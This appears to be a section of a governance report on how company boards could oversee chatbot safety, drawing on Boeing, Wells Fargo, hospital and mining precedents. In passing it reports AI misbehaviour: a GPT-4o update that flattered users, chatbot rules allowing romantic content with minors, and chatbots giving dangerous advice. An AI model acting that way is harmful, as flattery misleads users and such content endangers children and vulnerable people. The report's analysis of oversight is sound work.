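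| Tumbler Ridge account | Automated flag and staff debate, June 2025 | Banned the account without telling the police | Management decision, within two working days in June 2025 | Altman allegedly approved the decision |
| Meta's chatbot rules | The rules themselves, date unknown | Removed the passages in August 2025 | Management decision, before launch, but only if safety staff objected in writing | Zuckerberg allegedly rejected stricter limits |
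| Character.AI | Lawsuit in October 2024, if not earlier | Closed open-ended chat to minors in November 2025 | Outside event, within 24 hours of the lawsuit's arrival | None |

The Tumbler Ridge row overstates the merits of the proposed design. The design's trigger covers a refusal to warn the police only because someone added that clause with this case in mind. The rest of the trigger concerns launches and fixes declined for commercial reasons, so it would not have applied to a decision that OpenAI attributes to its reporting criteria.

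A more general rule would have brought the case to directors without relying on hindsight. The proposed quarterly paper lists every safety proposal about serious harm that management declined, which would include a recommendation to alert the police. US banking guidance already expected risk staff to tell directors about significant disagreements with the chief executive. Eight months passed between the ban and the attack, so a board that met quarterly would have had at least two chances to ask why some employees wanted to call the police and whether the threshold was too high.

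Directors should not normally decide whether one user is dangerous. They lack the training, and a large company might have too many disputed cases for a committee to consider each one. A better paper would have stated how often staff recommended a report to the police, how often management refused, and what the most serious refusals had in common. The directors could then have changed the threshold for reporting, although they might have agreed with management and left it alone.

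A trigger broad enough to catch the testers' doubts about GPT-4o is easy to write in hindsight, but it would have been hard to justify beforehand. The testers had a feeling about the model's tone but had made no written objection about death or grave injury. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and experienced testers could probably find something slightly wrong with any of them. Directors would soon stop paying attention if they heard about every such feeling.

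An ordinary audit could have caught the problem earlier. OpenAI's own rules discouraged flattery, and an auditor who compared them with the list of pre-launch tests would have seen that no test measured it. The auditor would not have needed to know what the April update would do. The directors would not have learned from the audit how bad the update was, but it could have led the company to add a test for flattery before release.

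Meta's case is the clearest example of a requirement that a board could have set in advance, because sexual exploitation of children was a known danger online long before chatbots. A board could have required its committee to approve any rule that permits romantic or sexual content involving minors. The four proposed triggers don't include this requirement, and they should. Their current wording depends on someone objecting, and if every department approves a bad rule, there may be no objection to report.

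The trigger for outside events would have applied to Character.AI, but it might have achieved little, because Garcia's lawsuit received wide press coverage and the directors probably heard of it without formal notice. It would, however, have added a decision with a default. For instance, romantic role-play with minors could have stopped within 72 hours unless the directors voted to keep it. They might still have voted to continue, but someone would have had to record their reasons.

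### Where evidence about directors may come from

Almost nothing public shows what any director knew in these four cases, apart from the disputed claims about Altman and Zuckerberg. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is supposed to receive regular reports on models after release. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee heard about the testers' doubts or the banned account before either became news.

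The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits are the most likely source of information about these decisions. On December 3, 2026, federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT be released on December 8 (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). OpenAI and Altman had fought to keep them sealed. Advice about weapons and explosives will not be made public for now.

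These conversations should show how alarming the messages were, which will help people judge the decision not to call the police, but they will not show who made that decision. Finding that out would take internal emails and testimony, which the plaintiffs may never obtain if the case ends early. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

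British Columbia's government has also sued OpenAI in California, after the company refused to give it the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). Separately, the province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI in September to hand over information about its policies, its practices and its dealings with Van Rootselaar. The company has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order (La Presse Canadienne, *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). The commissioner is investigating how ChatGPT uses personal data, so the documents may show the company's written rules but not who approved them.

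Other proceedings could produce evidence about different kinds of harm. According to OpenAI, a California court has combined mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding. Lawyers there could ask for records of the GPT-4o launch if their clients used that version. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over allegedly misleading claims that ChatGPT was safe. Its attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation connected with a shooting at Florida State University. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and monitor their chatbots' effects on children.

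Character.AI's bankruptcy could expose its directors to lawsuits more directly. Whoever ends up controlling the company's legal claims may be able to sue its former directors without showing demand futility, as the successor to the bankrupt company Teligent did. Such a lawsuit would depend on what the directors knew and when, whereas the injury cases depend mostly on what the company knew.

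## What board reporting achieved in other industries

The design for the example company borrows from aviation, banking and medicine. Whether that design is worth copying depends on what directors in such industries did with the information they received. Nobody appears to have tested this with an experiment, and the evidence is mainly two well-documented corporate failures, surveys of hospital boards and a study of mines.

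### Boeing before the crashes

The first of the two 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia on October 29, 2018, killed 189 people. The second, in Ethiopia on March 10, 2019, killed 157. In both crashes, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) describes what Boeing's directors knew before and after the first 737 MAX crash. The account follows the shareholders' allegations, which were never tested at trial, but the shareholders had drawn on more than 44,000 of Boeing's own documents. None of the board's five committees had a charter that mentioned aircraft safety. The audit committee handled risk in general, but it did not discuss the safety of the 737 MAX between the aircraft's development and its grounding.

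Engineers could take concerns to an internal Safety Review Board, which had no link to the directors. In the summer of 2018 a general manager at the 737 MAX factory wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off". He told the head of the 737 programme that the military had shut down operations over far less. The programme head replied that "the military isn't a profit making organization". None of these complaints reached the directors.

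A week after the first crash, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emailed the directors that the company believed the aircraft was safe. The directors first discussed the crash together on November 23, in a call that Muilenburg described as optional and for which no minutes exist. At their December meetings, they spent five minutes on a legal memo that covered the crash and other matters. In February 2019 they postponed any investigation of their own, and the second aircraft crashed two weeks later.

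### What directors received afterwards

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, added safety figures to his monthly board report three days after the second 737 MAX crash. The figures included lost workdays, injuries and near misses, which measure the safety of factory workers, so directors could not learn from them whether the aircraft were safe to fly.

In April 2019 Boeing's board spent more than two hours on the 737 MAX and set up a temporary committee, but more than half of that committee's 18 fact-finding sessions had only one director present. In August the board created a permanent Aerospace Safety Committee. The 2021 settlement with shareholders added binding rules. Lieff Cabraser's *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, a summary by the shareholders' lawyers, lists mandatory reports to the committee from the heads of aerospace safety and compliance.

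The settlement also created an ombudsperson for employees who do certification work on behalf of the FAA, the aviation regulator. According to the text published by Ombuds Blog (2021), the ombudsperson meets the safety committee without management present at least once a year, and can go directly to the committee at any time if management isn't dealing with a problem. The committee has a say in appointing and removing the ombudsperson.

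By 2022 Boeing's directors had much of what this report proposes for the example company. Zurn's 2026 ruling describes these reports:

| Report | Contents | Who received it |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial aircraft update | Safety and quality risks, and production targets | Full board, at every meeting |
| Global safety update | Safety initiatives | Full board, twice a year |
| Risk register | Figures and fixes for known risks, such as debris and poor records | Safety committee |
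| In-service safety report | Recent incidents, their causes and Boeing's response | Safety committee |
| Safety management update | Progress on the safety system, including the channel for staff concerns | Safety committee |
| Special attention report | Problems needing the committee's attention, such as the amount of repair work | Safety committee |
| Compliance risk report | Main legal risks, including false or mistaken certification | Audit committee, yearly |

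The in-service reports were meant to ensure that directors heard of a significant incident "within 24 hours or as soon as reasonably practicable".

### The door plug

In January 2024, a door plug blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in flight. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some versions of an aircraft have an exit, and this one was about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high. *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents, explains how it came loose.

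The aircraft's body had arrived from a supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, with faulty rivets next to the plug. Boeing's staff took out the four bolts so they could open the plug and reach the rivets, then failed to replace them. Nobody on duty had experience of opening or closing a plug. Nobody created a record of the removal, which would have triggered an inspection when the plug went back. Over later flights the plug moved upwards by fractions of an inch, too little for a routine check to reveal, until it came free.

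Directors had received reports on several of the conditions that led to this:

| Subject | What directors had seen | Connection with the accident |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced workers | Regular updates on recruitment and training | Nobody on duty knew how to open or close a plug |
| Defects from Spirit | Regular updates on defects and repairs | Faulty rivets made the repair necessary |
| Debris left in aircraft | Amount found per aircraft | None shown |
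| False or mistaken certification | A rate that had not improved since 2021 | A different failure of record-keeping |
| Missing removal records | FAA notices whose subject the papers apparently did not give | Without a record, nobody inspected the plug |

The board papers were vaguest on the most important subject, the procedure for removing parts. That procedure had documented compliance problems going back at least ten years. Boeing had made corrections and the FAA had accepted them, but the problems had continued. The shareholders could not show that any director knew this.

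The reforms seem to have made directors quicker to respond. The safety committee met within a day of the accident and twice more the following week. It also planned for some members to join a factory inspection held on January 18. After the first 737 MAX crash, the board had taken 25 days to hold an optional call. But a company that had already lost two aircraft and faced an immediate grounding might have moved quickly even without the reforms.

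The accident tore two headrests and a tray table from the seats nearest the hole and could easily have been worse, so the much lower number of injuries is not evidence that the reporting worked.

### Did the reports measure the right thing?

Boeing's papers contained many figures, but most measured how much trouble there was in the factory. In June 2023, for example, the committee learned that the share of work needing repair had risen by 2.4% since 2022. The committee could not tell from that figure whether workers recorded each repair and put every part back. According to JD Supra, Boeing's own assessments between 2021 and 2023 had found that work done out of sequence could lead it to deliver an aircraft unfit to fly. It is unclear whether directors saw those assessments.

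Missing records are hard to count because the system has no entry for them. If workers remove parts 1,000 times but record only 950 of the removals, the database shows 950 properly recorded removals. To find the other 50, someone has to compare the aircraft with the paperwork. Similarly, to find harmful conversations that a chatbot company's classifier missed, someone has to review conversations it didn't flag.

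The figures on staff concerns were just as hard to interpret. In December 2023, a month before the accident, the committee heard that employees had submitted fewer reports than in 2022. That could mean the factory had fewer problems, or that workers had stopped expecting anyone to fix them. Shareholders alleged in a separate federal lawsuit that employees had submitted hundreds of reports, but management showed the committee only a handful of closed ones as examples. They also alleged that the 24-hour rule covered only aircraft already in service, so a dangerous problem in the factory would not have triggered it.

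Directors can't fairly be expected to know about one procedure among the thousands Boeing uses. CBS News quoted NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy as saying the deficiencies "should have been evident" to Boeing and the FAA, which have far more engineers than the board does. But directors could have asked for a list of problems that had returned after management reported fixing them. A procedure that had failed for ten years would have belonged near the top. This is the best argument from Boeing's history for including repeat harms among the seven measures proposed for the example company.

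### What Wells Fargo's risk committee was told

Wells Fargo's directors discussed the bank's sales practices, but they had the wrong numbers. Under pressure to meet sales targets, employees in the US bank's retail division sold customers products they didn't need and sometimes opened accounts without permission. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) gives the findings of four independent directors and an outside law firm, based on 100 interviews and a search of 35 million documents.

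The House Committee on Financial Services' *Republican Staff Report* cites an internal investigation that found an increase in sales misrepresentation in 2004. An internal report recommended reducing or ending the sales incentives and no longer threatening to fire employees who missed their targets. Shared Assessments, a trade body for risk managers, says these recommendations never reached senior executives or the board. Management did not present sales practices to directors as a noteworthy risk until 2014.

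In May 2015, managers told the Wells Fargo board's risk committee that the bank had dismissed about 230 employees over sales practices. That was about 4% of the roughly 5,300 employees dismissed over about five years. Directors learned the total only in September 2016, when the bank settled with regulators and the Los Angeles city attorney.

Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail division, and her risk officer had kept the number from the board. The investigators thought they probably wanted to handle the problem on their own terms, not to encourage misconduct. That explanation is plausible, and it makes the case more relevant to AI companies, because a product head who believes a fix is coming has a similar reason not to tell directors about a problem.

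The directors share some of the blame. JD Supra criticised the risk committee for failing to ask for basic information such as the number of dismissals. Once the committee had a figure of 230, it could have asked what period and which parts of the bank it covered. The directors also commissioned the investigation into events during their own tenure, which gave the investigators an interest in blaming management. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed, so the report lacks her account.

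Even the correct figure would have counted punished employees rather than harmed customers. The investigators found a more useful measure in the bank's own data, the share of new accounts in which customers had deposited more than a trivial sum. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, so the share left practically empty rose from about 10% to more than 20%. Customers leave accounts empty for various reasons, but a rise that large should have prompted questions years before the scandal became public.

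In early 2015, management told the board that its corrective action was working. By then, dismissals had been falling for more than a year and customers were using a larger share of their new accounts, a share that had passed 95% by 2016. Management may have been right that the problem was shrinking while hiding how large it was.

### What the directors did once they knew

The bank announced in September 2016, with the board's agreement, that it would end its retail sales targets. The directors also began their investigation that month and took back $19 million of Tolstedt's unvested share awards. They later separated the roles of chair and chief executive, dismissed five senior executives from the retail division and set up regular reports from a new ethics office. Pay penalties totaled more than $180 million, including a further $28 million from the former chief executive, John Stumpf,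 according to Wells Fargo (2017).

This shows how much power the directors had not been using. The number may not have been their only reason to act, since it reached them along with fines and public anger. Fox Business' *Wells Claws Back $75 Million More From Ex-Executives* reported that an adviser to large investors had recommended voting against 12 of the bank's 15 directors, so those directors also had their own seats to defend.

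The reforms also did not satisfy regulators quickly. Almost a year after the directors published their findings, the Federal Reserve (2018) wrote to the bank that its board "must take steps to improve reporting from senior management".

### Hospital boards and patients

Hospitals offer more cases to compare, and their results are easier to measure. Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein surveyed the board chairs of about 1,000 nonprofit US hospitals for *Hospital Governance and the Quality of Care* (2010). Fewer than half the boards counted quality of care among their top two priorities. Boards were considerably more active on quality at hospitals that scored well on it than at hospitals that scored badly. Among the chairs of low-scoring hospitals, 58% thought their hospital was better than typical, and none thought it was worse.

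*Board Oversight of Quality* (Jiang and colleagues, 2009) linked a survey of US hospital leaders to data on treatment and deaths. Hospitals tended to do better on both if their boards had a quality committee, put quality on the agenda and used figures with national benchmarks. Hospitals that based part of executives' performance reviews on quality also tended to have better results.

*Hospital Board and Management Practices Are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance on Clinical Quality Metrics* (Tsai, Jha and colleagues, 2015) examines how the effect might work in hospitals in the United States and England. Where boards paid more attention to clinical quality, managers monitored it better, and better-managed hospitals gave better care. This explanation is plausible because directors don't treat patients and can help them only by changing what managers do.

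However, all three studies compared hospitals without changing anything in them. A wealthy hospital can afford both good nurses and good analysts, so its patients may do well for reasons unrelated to its board papers. Directors may also enjoy discussing quality more when the results are good. The bias can also run the other way. If a board starts demanding reports after a run of deaths, close attention will be associated with bad care, even if it later saves lives.

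*Hospital Board Oversight of Quality and Patient Safety* (Millar, Mannion and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 122 papers and found that much of the research consisted of one-off surveys in the United States. A better test would introduce the same reporting system at different hospitals in a random order and follow their patients. The English training project described earlier did not follow patients.

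### Mines that had to publish their safety records

The mining research that Allmendinger and colleagues mention comes closer to showing cause. A 2010 US law required listed companies to include their mines' safety records in their financial reports. The government already published those records online, so the law mainly changed where people saw them. *The Real Effects of Mandated Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to comply with mines whose owners did not.

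Injuries fell by 13% at the affected mines relative to the others, and safety citations fell by 11%. Output per worker also fell, by about 0.9%, which suggests that the mines slowed down to work more safely. Government inspectors issue the citations, so citations would not have fallen if companies had merely stopped recording injuries.

Some doubt remains about the cause, because Congress passed the law a few months after an explosion killed 29 people at a mine owned by Massey Energy, a listed company. The explosion may have put more pressure to improve on other listed owners than on private ones, regardless of what they had to publish.

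The study tests public disclosure, not reporting to directors. Its evidence from share prices and investment funds suggests that the law worked by making people more aware of safety problems. Some of those people may have been directors, but the study can't separate them from investors. A confidential board paper would put no outside pressure on a company. Allmendinger and colleagues also cite a case of public disclosure in AI, in which companies reduced differences in their systems' error rates between groups after an independent audit published them.

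### What carries over to AI products

The lesson about who reports to directors applies to a chatbot company with little change. Wells Fargo's directors depended for information on the division that had caused the problem, and Boeing's directors had no channel for engineers' warnings before 2019. An AI company can give a safety head or an ombudsperson direct access to directors as easily as an aircraft maker can. It could also let directors hear directly from injured people. The Justice Department proposed something similar for Boeing in a plea agreement that a court later rejected. The agreement would have required the board to meet with the crash victims' families if they wished.

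Quarterly averages carry over less well to AI companies. A mine or a hospital works in much the same way from month to month, so its directors can compare one quarter with another. If a chatbot changes every week, its quarterly average combines results from 13 different versions. Suppose 12,500 of the example company's users normally receive dangerous advice each week, and a faulty update doubles that number for one week before engineers replace it. The weekly average for the quarter rises only to about 13,500, which is within the range of error in the specimen board paper. Directors would not notice that the update had exposed another 12,500 people to dangerous advice unless the paper also gave the figure for the worst week and the version of the model in use.

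Long repair plans have the same weakness. A chatbot company would replace its model many times during two years of work like Boeing's on false and mistaken certification, and nobody could be sure the original problem was still the right one to fix.

An outside record of harm is the hardest condition to reproduce. An air crash is public within hours, and investigators can examine the wreckage. Mine inspectors visit whether or not the owner invites them, and a bank's empty accounts stay in its database. When someone acts on a chatbot's advice at home, there may be no witness, and the company may be the only organisation with a copy of the conversation. Directors of a chatbot company should therefore trust a low count of harms less than directors of an airline or a mine would, and spend more on searching for unreported cases.

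AI companies also face weaker outside pressure. After the door plug failed, the FAA limited Boeing to 38 new 737 MAX aircraft a month and refused to lift the cap until it was satisfied with quality. A chatbot company usually doesn't need permission to release an update, so directors who want a similar limit will generally have to impose it themselves.
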